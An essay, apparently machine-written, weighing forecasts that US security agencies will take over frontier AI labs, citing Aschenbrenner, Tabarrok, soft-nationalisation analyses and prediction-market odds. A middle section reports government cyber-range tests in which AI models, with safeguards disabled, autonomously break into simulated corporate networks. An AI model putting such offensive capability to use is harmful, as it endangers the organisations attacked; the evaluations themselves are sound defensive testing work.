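# Arguments that US security agencies will not take over frontier AI

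## What a takeover would be, and who predicts one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program, reason and carry out long tasks across many subjects. A handful of American companies, called frontier labs, train them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that do the calculating. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

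Some forecasters expect the US national-security state to take control of frontier AI companies, because they think no government leaves a technology this powerful to private firms. Others think it will not happen. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "the government" and "take over" can each mean several things.

The security agencies are the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, and the other US defence and intelligence services. They do not include the Commerce Department or its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. A civilian office checking a model for hazards is very different from an intelligence service deciding who may use it.

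Ownership and control also come apart more often than the word "nationalisation" suggests. Nationalisation transfers a company's ownership to the state, and with it the claim on profits. Control means making the decisions. The Food and Drug Administration owns no drug company and still decides which medicines reach pharmacies, while a government with a tenth of a lab's shares might collect dividends for years without choosing anything the lab trained. State involvement in a frontier lab can take five degrees, and only the last requires any shares:

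1. Customer. The state buys what the lab sells, as the Pentagon does when it pays for its staff to use a commercial model.
2. Tester. Officials examine a model and report what they find, and the company decides what to do about it. CAISI does this work.
3. Holder of release authority. The company chooses what to build, but the state decides whether and to whom the company may make it available. The 2026 order against Fable 5, an Anthropic model, is the case to look at here.
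4. Director of the work. The state sets the research programme, picks the people who may take part and keeps or releases the results. The model is Los Alamos, the hidden New Mexico town where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb under what AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes as total secrecy and centralised control.
5. Owner. The state holds the company itself. No frontier lab is in this position, though Donald Trump floated partial government ownership in June 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported.

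Takeover here means that security agencies direct or own a lab on the state's behalf and decide, in place of the company, what it trains, who has access and what it releases. Trump's idea would not meet that definition on its own, because a partial stake can leave every technical decision with the managers, and a Treasury that holds shares is not a security agency. A veto over every release is harder to classify, because it is a lot of power. Some forecasters expect the state to accumulate that kind of power through contracts, testing, orders and access rules while the labs stay private. They call this soft nationalisation, and it is a rival forecast to takeover, with its own evidence.

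Predicting a takeover is also different from arguing for or against one. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the public cannot leave with oligarchs. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that every communications revolution brings calls for central control and that Americans should reject them this time too. Neither predicts whether a takeover will happen, and a reader could agree with Ackerman and still expect that it never will.

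### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Sceptics usually have Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction in mind. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says this was because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as leaking. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and at the same time launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental job a person can. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* tells this history. The fund gives him a financial interest in the AI boom, though not obviously in the government's role in it.

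In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that "effective compute" will rise about 100,000-fold over four years. The compute behind the largest models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2 times, which makes a hundredfold increase over four years. He estimates that algorithms improve at about the same pace, which adds another hundredfold. The remaining factor of roughly ten comes from what he calls "unhobbling", which means turning a raw model into something that can use tools and finish a job. He compares the total rise to the leap from GPT-2, which occasionally managed a few coherent sentences, to GPT-4, which did well in high-school exams. On that basis he calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible".

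The forecast requires far more computing hardware, and *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later essay in *Situational Awareness*, gives rough figures. It puts the largest training cluster in 2022 at the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costing some $500 million. It projects that the largest cluster will have the equivalent of about a million chips in 2026, cost tens of billions of dollars and draw a gigawatt of power, and that it will reach ten million chips by 2028. It also projects that world investment in AI will double every year, reaching about $500 billion in 2026.

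Next he argues that the result would decide wars. Once AI can do AI research, he expects it to improve itself quickly into superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than people, which could then do decades of weapons research in a few years. In *the free world must prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, he compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. The US-led coalition was no larger than the Iraqi army but had, by his estimate, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if AI improves itself fast enough. He also thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them.

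If so, the secrets are worth almost any effort to steal. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a thief who took the weights would have the finished product, while the algorithmic secrets would be worth at least a tenfold increase in the thief's computing power. He thinks the labs protect both about as well as an ordinary start-up protects its software. Proper protection would require data centres cut off from outside networks, researchers working in secure government-style facilities, intensive vetting and constant monitoring of staff, and repeated attack tests by the NSA or a similar body. A government can also threaten employees with prison for leaking secrets, which a company cannot do. He cites a security expert's estimate that even an all-out private effort would probably fail to keep the weights from China if China made them its top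 priority, and concludes that success "will only be possible with government help".

The last step is political. In *IV. The Project*, the *Situational Awareness* essay on government, he recalls how the United States went from near-indifference to shutdown within weeks in March 2020, and expects AI to cause a similarly abrupt change. In his forecast, the mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027. By "late 26/27/28" the core research team, a few hundred people, moves to a secure location and the state-backed project is under way. The leading labs merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power. He says this need not be literal nationalisation, because the state could direct the work without owning the labs. They might relate to the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or join the big cloud companies and the government in a joint venture,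 which would make the work "functionally a project of the national security state".

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reads the essays as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, which overstates the case, given the Boeing comparison. But Dubach has a point, because Aschenbrenner mixes prediction with advocacy. He spends much of the essay arguing that a government project is the only sane option, because no chief executive should command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal and competing start-ups will not slow down for safety. He then treats these reasons why officials should act as reasons why they will, though governments quite often fail to act when there is a good argument that they must.

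Aschenbrenner's argument seems weakest where it moves from security to control. If he is right about espionage, labs need cleared staff, guarded buildings and the NSA's help. Defence contractors have worked under such requirements for decades and remained private companies with their own managers. The conclusion that an agency will decide what to train also requires the premise that officials will see superintelligence as a weapon first and a product second. Aschenbrenner defends that premise, but a sceptic can reject it and still accept all the numbers in his charts.

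### The espionage version

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security, emphasize spying more. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special-forces operators, intelligence professionals, lab researchers and constitutional lawyers. Its central claim is that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier labs. The Harrises add that US agencies do not spy on American companies and so know little about what the labs have, while China faces no such restraint. An advance at a private American lab may therefore strengthen China's military before it strengthens America's.

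That argument depends less than Aschenbrenner's does on superintelligence arriving soon. If the labs leak today, the case for moving the work somewhere safer holds even if superintelligence is some way off, although the stakes rise as it gets closer. The Harrises also consider physical security. They toured a data centre with former special-forces operators, one of whom judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months, idling a facility worth about $2 billion. The components inside also often come from abroad. One Taiwan-based company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that supervise a server even when it is switched off.

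Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much of this to believe. Many of the sources are anonymous, Harris and Harris have blacked out passages on the most alarming attacks, and the claim about Chinese penetration is the judgement of people they interviewed, backed by a few public cases such as a former Google engineer's theft of trade secrets. The forecast is also more cautious than it first looks. Harris and Harris note that a commission advising Congress on China has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and they expect that if a national project comes, officials will recognise the need suddenly. They leave open whether the state should then nationalise the labs, put them under contract or steer them at arm's length with funding and infrastructure, and only some of these would be a takeover.

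### Where the dates stand at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecast of AI spending was, if anything, too low. He predicted $500 billion for 2026, while Goldman Sachs's baseline for that year's capital expenditure on AI (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips and data centres) is $765 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts all capital expenditure by the five largest US technology firms alone at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that in 2026. These figures measure slightly different things, but both 2026 figures are well above Aschenbrenner's. They do not settle much about a takeover, however, since private investors are spending the money.

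The sombre mood has also arrived, roughly when predicted. The president has talked of part-ownership, and the White House now has a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that after its first meeting, in late 2026, Clayton said companies and the government must guard against both commercial and state-sponsored spying. He cited the case of an OpenAI employee whom the FBI had just charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, but he did not say that a foreign state was behind it.

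Aschenbrenner named the discovery of spies in the labs as a likely trigger for the project. So far, the response to one employee's alleged bugging has been a criminal prosecution and committee work: a risk study by the president's science advisers, and groups on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. None of this gives an agency the power to decide what OpenAI trains. But this is only a weak test of his prediction, because the alleged bugging is a much smaller shock than proof that China had copied a lab's weights.

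No takeover has visibly begun. No public report describes core researchers moving to a secure site, and the labs have not merged. Anthropic instead priced its first public share sale on 18 November 2026, at $81.3 billion, according to Day (2026), *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, a polemic about Nvidia that is a poor source for contested claims. A listing does not rule out a takeover, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin are also listed companies, but it makes outright nationalisation harder because there are now many more shareholders to compensate.

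It is too early for sceptics to claim they were right, for two reasons. First, Aschenbrenner's prediction runs to 2028, and he expected the government to be late and clumsy, as it was with the bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, and the full effort began only in December 1941. A slow start therefore fits his prediction, which makes it difficult to refute before 2028. Second, a takeover could be secret. Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, so a lack of public evidence counts for less than it normally would. It still counts for something, since a few hundred of the most sought-after engineers in the world could hardly leave San Francisco unnoticed, and the trillions he expects would have to come from Congress.

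Sceptics do not rest their case on the calendar. They give six reasons to expect that the move will not come at all:

- Private companies already pay for and own the computing power, on a scale that the government would struggle to match.
- The security agencies have too few people who could run a frontier lab, and little to offer those who can.
- The chips and the machines that make them come from a supply chain spread over several countries, so an agency that seized the American labs would hold only one part of it.
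- Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, would go on circulating after a takeover and reduce what the state gained by it.
- The AI industry has enough money and political access to resist.
- The Trump administration has made removing rules on AI part of its programme, and a seizure would run against it.

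## The sceptics' case that the state will buy AI and leave it private

Most of those six reasons concern how difficult or expensive a takeover would be. The more general argument behind them is that the security agencies would gain too little from a takeover to bother. The United States has fought its wars with steel, electricity and computers made by private companies, and when it needed more, it mostly placed bigger orders. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts the same outcome because the agencies have little expertise, but the more general argument would hold even if they had plenty.

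### The argument from electricity

The fullest version appeared in July 2024, a month after Aschenbrenner's essays. Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts most of Aschenbrenner's forecast, including the growth in computing power, the arrival of AGI and its importance in military competition. He disputes only the inference from military importance to state control. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

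1. Many technologies have been vital in war and have spread fast. If that were enough to bring on a Manhattan Project, electricity would have had one, since every tank and missile depends on it.
2. It did not. Private firms developed electricity and still supply most of it. Steel, explosives, computing and the internet went much the same way. The government buys all of them and is often not even the largest customer.
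3. The state could afford to remain a customer because it kept its secrets in the last few steps of production. A rival with electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without particular engineers and blueprints.
4. Taking over the earlier steps would have cost a great deal and protected nothing extra.
5. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Governments directly oversee an unusually large share of the supply chain and of the final demand.
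6. AI is more like electricity than like a warhead, because a model needs tools, data and a task before it can do anything military.

He concludes that the state can buy models from private labs and keep secret whatever it adds to them.

The argument depends most on step 6, which Tabarrok takes from Aschenbrenner's own account of "unhobbling" a raw model. In one of Aschenbrenner's examples, GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, while Devin, a software agent that wraps tools around a model, solved between 14% and 23%. Tabarrok points out that Devin's makers built their own product without owning a model. The Pentagon could likewise rent a model and supply the war plans, sensor data and target lists, which it already knows how to keep secret. Aschenbrenner wants AGI secrets guarded like the blueprints of the B-21 bomber, and Tabarrok replies that much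 of a bomber's supply chain is also private and open.

The state has been more than a customer in these industries. The Pentagon's research agency paid for the network that became the internet, and the Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The Army still owns the Tennessee plant that makes much of its high explosive, and pays the defence company BAE Systems to run it. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. But no agency ended up running any of these industries as a whole, and even during the steel seizure the companies' own presidents went on managing the mills. The record seems to support Tabarrok on the outcome, though it suggests there could be rough episodes like the steel seizure on the way.

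A bigger problem with the bomber comparison is that hiding the last steps of production protects a secret only if a rival would find those steps hard. That is true of a stealth bomber, but for AI the order is closer to the reverse, because training the model requires a fortune in chips, while a few engineers can build decent tools around it in months. A thief with the weights could do the finishing work himself, which is why Aschenbrenner worries about the weights. Tabarrok doesn't really answer this objection. The essay's conclusion may hold anyway, since a private contractor can guard a secret under government rules, but the state would then be a customer with many demands about who works at the lab and how the lab stores its files.

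### How much a model still needs

In 2024 step 6 fairly described the models on sale. The best test of whether it still holds comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. AISI places them in simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and records how far they get without human help. Tabarrok's argument depends on how much somebody has to add to a model before it is a weapon, and these tests come close to measuring that.

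AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports April 2026 results for a new Anthropic model. The first part was a set of short exercises in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. The second part was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to complete control, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders, and AISI did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once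 someone had given it access.

These figures were out of date within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the same model finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier version had always failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10. AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models complete four times out of five, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both new models then beat the trend. AISI says these results understate what the models can do, because it gave them only a simple set of tools and tightly limited how much text they could process.

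AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, "Zero Energy", which it expected to defeat every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no route planted by the designers for the attacker to find. The model starts on a computer loaded with standard hacking tools, with a network connection but no login. It must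 recover the scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and the older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

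How the models worked matters more for Tabarrok's argument than their score. AISI gave them only the objective. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Tabarrok describes a state that buys a raw model and adds the tools in secret, but here, for less than the price of a plane ticket, the model made much of the tooling itself during the job.

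There are several reasons to discount the result. AISI switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. No human or AI security team was watching the network, and AISI had disabled one of Windows's defences because it clashed with the simulation. The systems ran on software updates from before September 2026, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services most companies now rely on. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, so they never had to break in from outside.

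Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI thinks the models can probably do more on this kind of task than it saw, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results.

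### What this does to the nuclear comparison

For attacks on computer networks, AI has moved much closer to the nuclear case on Tabarrok's measure. The attacker now needs to supply only a goal, a way in, a few hundred dollars and a copy of the model without its safeguards, which is far less than the military-only finishing work he had in mind. His essay is out of date on this point, and a sceptic who repeats the 2024 version will probably lose the argument.

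Nuclear weapons were exceptional because they were hard to defend against and could decide a war within hours, as well as because they needed little finishing. A network attack may fail because someone patched a server that morning, and the defender can use the same model to look for the vulnerability first. A stolen administrator password can be very serious, particularly if the network runs a power grid, but it wouldn't decide a war that quickly.

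Governments already buy cyber weapons from private companies. Brokers sell them undisclosed software flaws, and other firms sell finished spyware. US agencies buy from private suppliers as well as building their own tools, and the US government has not seen a need to nationalise the sellers. This may be the best evidence left for the customer argument, since the product is already a weapon when the state buys it. The comparison is imperfect because a broker sells a handful of flaws, while a frontier model might find hundreds.

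Only governments buy warheads, so a state monopoly on them took nothing away from ordinary customers. Businesses, however, pay for frontier models to write software, and the skill that makes the models good at writing it also makes them good at breaking it. AISI regards attack capability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. An agency could not take over the weapon and leave the commercial product alone, because both are the same model. That makes a takeover much more expensive than Aschenbrenner's bomb analogy suggests, but it also removes the separate, secret last step that Tabarrok relied on to argue that a takeover is unnecessary.

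Nuclear law has dealt with a similar mixture of military and commercial uses. Congress gave the government a monopoly on bomb material in 1946, when hardly anyone else had a use for it. Once companies wanted to generate power, Congress let them own reactors under licence in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964. The state gave up exclusive ownership where there was commercial demand but kept the power to decide who could have what. Something similar could happen with AI without any agency running a lab.

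Only the safeguards still separate the commercial Astra from the version that beat Zero Energy, and OpenAI controls them. A security agency that wanted to control the weapon would therefore care most about who gets the model without safeguards. Deciding who gets it is a form of release authority, and it doesn't require owning shares. So Tabarrok's prediction that the labs will stay private holds up fairly well, but his prediction that the government will be only a customer looks much weaker than it did in 2024.

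All of this concerns cyber attacks. AISI's ranges don't test missile design or air campaigns, for which a model would still need factories, sensors and the armed forces' own data. In those fields the comparison with electricity seems about as apt as before.

### Opponents of nationalisation are not always forecasting

Tabarrok makes a prediction. Many of the people whom sceptics cite alongside him are saying only what the government ought to do.

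Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the government taking stakes in AI companies. He argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting firms try them, whereas a government with a stake would have officials choosing the firms and the technical solutions. He prefers broad taxes or generally applicable rules. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, from "soft" nationalisation, meaning equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Forecasters of soft nationalisation use the term differently, to mean government control rather than shareholding. Thierer wrote in June 2026 because he thought both kinds were gaining ground. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and senior Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares.

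NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, similarly opposes federal stakes in the labs in *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization*. It argues that Washington moves too slowly, that officials could use their shares to influence what chatbots tell people, and that regulators would protect the companies the government part-owned against new competitors. The last argument seems the strongest because it doesn't depend on officials having bad intentions. A Treasury with billions in OpenAI shares would have a financial reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals.

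These arguments could support a forecast only if the people in power believe them and act on them. NetChoice's own account gives little reason to expect that, since it describes the idea as gaining traction in Washington. Both writers also worry mainly about the government as a shareholder, but the NSA would not need to own shares to decide who can use a model.

Arguments for nationalization call for the same caution. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue that the state should step in if private investors lose faith in the two labs. They say both labs began as a safeguard against corporate AI and then gave way to the same market incentives as everyone else. Because their proposal concerns what should follow a financial failure, it is little evidence of whether security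 agencies will seize a lab that is doing well.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, offered something like a forecast in March 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were in open dispute. Wilkins, in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, quotes him as saying that it had long seemed to him "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". He added that he obviously did not know, but that "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". The second remark is fair but weak evidence for the sceptics. Altman runs one of the companies in question, he limited the claim to the current trajectory, and that trajectory has since included the talks about government shares and the success of OpenAI's models against Zero Energy.

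Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a large supplier of software to the Pentagon, was more worried. He told a conference around the same time that Silicon Valley was inviting nationalisation if it destroyed white-collar jobs and also refused to work with the military. Fortune (2026) reported that by June he was saying "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. Karp has an interest too, because warning that the government will seize unhelpful companies is good publicity for Palantir, which works with the military. Kevin Roose, a technology journalist and podcast host, wondered whether the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was an early "dress rehearsal" for nationalisation.

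### What forecasters have put numbers on

Several forecasting sites have asked about this directly. Their questions differ in wording and deadline, and the numbers move with both.

- Metaculus is a site where volunteers post probabilities and receive scores for accuracy. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) continues "or project before 2029?" In October 2025 the answer stood at 20%, from 82 forecasters. By June 2026 Metaculus showed 23%.
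- Kalshi is an exchange where people bet real money. Its question is whether the US government "takes operational control of any private AI company or project" before 1 January 2030. Octagon AI, which tracks the market, recorded a fall from 43% to 34% on 16 April 2026 and a return to 43% two days later.
- On Manifold, where people bet with play money, Manifold's *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* stood at 23% in April 2026, with a deadline of 2030. "Control" there means direct and dominant managerial authority.
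- Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* stood at 14% in the same month. Only four people had traded on it.
- Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* covers ownership or control of any major lab. It stood at 23% in September 2025, with nine traders.

The Manifold figures are unreliable, because a couple of enthusiasts could move them in an afternoon. In February 2025 another Manifold question gave a 42% chance that the state would nationalise a top US lab by 2030, and the later, lower numbers may reflect different traders as much as different news. Kalshi traders bet real money, but the price there dropped nine points and recovered within two days. Octagon AI found no explanation for the swing, which suggests a thin market. Metaculus is probably the best of the three, because it has the most forecasters and its estimate has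 moved least. That estimate rose by only three points between October 2025 and June 2026, a period that included the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Forecasters there seem to have thought the dispute raised the probability slightly, if at all.

Still, sceptics usually sound as if they think the chance is lower than one in five within three years. None of these questions covers takeover in the strict sense, since control by the Commerce Department would count as much as control by the Pentagon. Metaculus drafted separate questions on soft and hard nationalisation for each large lab, under the title *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, but had not opened them to forecasts by October 2025. The latest of the forecasts above dates from June 2026, about six months before AISI announced the Zero Energy results.

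A small expert survey addresses the question more directly. For *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran a workshop with six professional forecasters and five specialists in US AI policy. The participants first looked at who had developed comparable inventions, such as the computer and the atomic bomb. They then estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI at an advanced level that the researchers label AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States reaches that level first, by 2035. The average estimate was 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy specialists at 40%. The average 90% confidence interval was wide, from 11% to 61%.

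The participants also estimated that, if such a project did happen, there was on average a 46% chance that the military or the intelligence services would run it and a 54% chance that a civilian department such as Energy would. Multiplying the 46% by their average estimate that the project would happen gives roughly a 16% chance of a state-led project under the security agencies. This calculation is crude, but it is the nearest thing to a published probability of takeover, and it implies odds of about five to one against.

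Of the 34%, 23 points went to a consortium led by the government (14) and a single private contractor (9). In both cases the state leads the project, but the companies survive with their shareholders and managers. The other 11 points were split between a nationalised company (4), a government laboratory (4) and legal compulsion of a private company (3).

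## The rival forecast of government control without ownership

Forecasters of soft nationalisation agree with the sceptics that the government probably won't buy or seize the AI companies. But they doubt that the companies will stay in charge, because they think government control will arrive piece by piece, without anyone announcing a project.

### Adding control as concern grows

The research group Convergence Analysis set out this view in *Soft Nationalization: How the US Government Will Control AI Labs* (2024), largely as an answer to Aschenbrenner. It gives three reasons why the government is unlikely to consolidate the labs into one project:

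- Officials mostly believe that competition gave the United States its lead. A merger would remove the rivals, the incentives and the variety of approaches, and Washington has leaned towards private provision since the 1980s.
- The industry is too big and too entangled. Convergence Analysis counted more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which is unlike nuclear research or anything the United States has nationalised. The state could try to take only Google's AI lab and leave the rest of Google, but the company has built its long-term plans around the lab's models.
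- Officials can get what they want with less trouble.

The last reason matters most, because a frightened government can usually find money and lawyers. That reason depends on what officials want. Convergence Analysis thinks they care about a fairly narrow set of things, such as cyber operations, weapons development and keeping the technology from China, and much less about everyday commercial uses such as accounting. Ownership would therefore bring them a legal fight and a lot of control they don't need.

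That distinction was easier to make before the same model could be both a commercial product and a cyber weapon. Government control is now harder to keep narrow, which probably strengthens the forecast that it will grow.

Convergence Analysis lists 13 policy levers, or sets of measures, most of which range from mild to severe. On training, officials could ask labs to report large runs, then require advance approval, then license developers, and finally ban some work. Oversight could begin with reports and end with permanent government staff inside the lab, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Measures for lab staff range from security clearances through travel limits to government employment. Officials choose a combination that seems sufficient and is legally and politically feasible, and add to it as concern grows. Full ownership is a last resort, at the far end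 of one of these scales.

Convergence Analysis illustrates the process with invented scenarios. In one, set in 2029, American intelligence learns that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The government responds by funding joint development with the labs, requiring clearances, restricting the export of research, putting its own people on company boards and issuing permits for advanced chips, but the labs stay private. In another, set in 2035, a biotech start-up's AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses, and the government buys the whole firm. Buying makes more sense there than it would at Google, because the start-up is small and its product is too dangerous to sell.

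Some early readers objected that these reasons treat AI as an ordinary technology. They argued that if the president believed superintelligence was close, officials would work out the compensation and legal problems. Convergence Analysis replied that politicians might need three to five years to become that worried, and would use many of the milder measures in the meantime. This is a fair point about the order of events, but it leaves open the possibility of full nationalisation at the end. It also depends on AI developing slowly enough to give politicians that much time.

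Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, also doubt that light regulation can last. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they say they have seen no credible story in which it is stable, because they expect governments to become more involved as AI becomes militarily and economically important. They see a US national project as one possible result. On their view, soft nationalisation may be only a stage, so a sceptic who concedes it can't assume it would last.

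### The three stages in the 2026 version

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* updates the forecast to the summer of 2026, after the government's order against Fable 5. It describes an escalation in three stages:

1. Visibility. The government learns what the labs are doing, through mandatory reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters and security requirements.
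2. Conditional permission. Officials get a say. They have access to training runs, hold back some releases, restrict the publication of weights, and require checks on who uses the riskiest capabilities.
3. Operational integration. The labs work inside the state's security system, with classified development, secure facilities, dependence on defence and intelligence contracts, and computing capacity that the government can direct.

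Seizure becomes a serious option only if these stages fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington towards operational integration or beyond. One is a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, particularly if the lab says that general release would be unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Another is a large training run that officials hear about too late. The others are military dependence on the models and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough.

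The Cairo Review predicts that US control of the labs will stay indirect for as long as possible, for reasons similar to Convergence Analysis's. The labs are tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals, business software and consumer products. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. It therefore predicts that the labs will come to resemble defence contractors, with government orders taking priority in a crisis.

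At that point the forecast is hard to tell apart from the milder version of Aschenbrenner's, in which the labs relate to the Pentagon as Boeing does. Operational integration could amount to a takeover without a change of ownership if the Pentagon or the NSA used it to decide what a lab trained. Conditional permission is further from a takeover, and the Commerce Department could administer much of it. The two sides therefore disagree about more than how likely a takeover is, because some forecasters of soft nationalisation predict a regulated industry and others a militarised one.

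The stages have also not arrived in order. Operational integration had already begun, since the Cairo Review itself reports that Claude was running in classified government systems and that Anthropic had engineers embedded in the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. Meanwhile, visibility remained partly optional, because the June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary 30-day period of early government access. The stages look more like three kinds of control that grow side by side, at different speeds and in different agencies. This doesn't refute the forecast, but it makes it less useful, because nobody can predict the next stage from the current one.

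### Which sceptical arguments apply to control

If the government does not need to own the labs, some of the six reasons for doubting a takeover lose most of their force.

- The scale of private money counts almost entirely against ownership. The Treasury would have to buy the labs and then keep paying for their chips, whereas a rule costs it very little and the companies bear the cost of complying. Private spending even makes control more attractive, because investors go on paying for data centres on which the state could claim priority. The limit is that investors would stop paying if officials blocked too many products.
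- Thin expertise counts against both, but unequally. Directing a training programme takes hundreds of people who understand it. Blocking a release takes an official with a legal power and a reason, and somebody else can supply the reason, as Amazon reportedly did before the order against Fable 5. A shortage of experts would make control cruder without preventing it, although it is a real obstacle to operational integration.
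- The global supply chain counts mainly against ownership. The United States already restricts which advanced chips foreign manufacturers may supply to China, and it does this with export controls, without owning the factories.
- Open-weight models count at least as much against control. A veto over an American release achieves little if people can download something nearly as good, while an owner would at least keep the researchers, the chips and the unreleased work. The Cairo Review accepts this cost. It expects each new government power over releases to make open models more attractive, particularly Chinese ones, because Washington cannot withdraw them.
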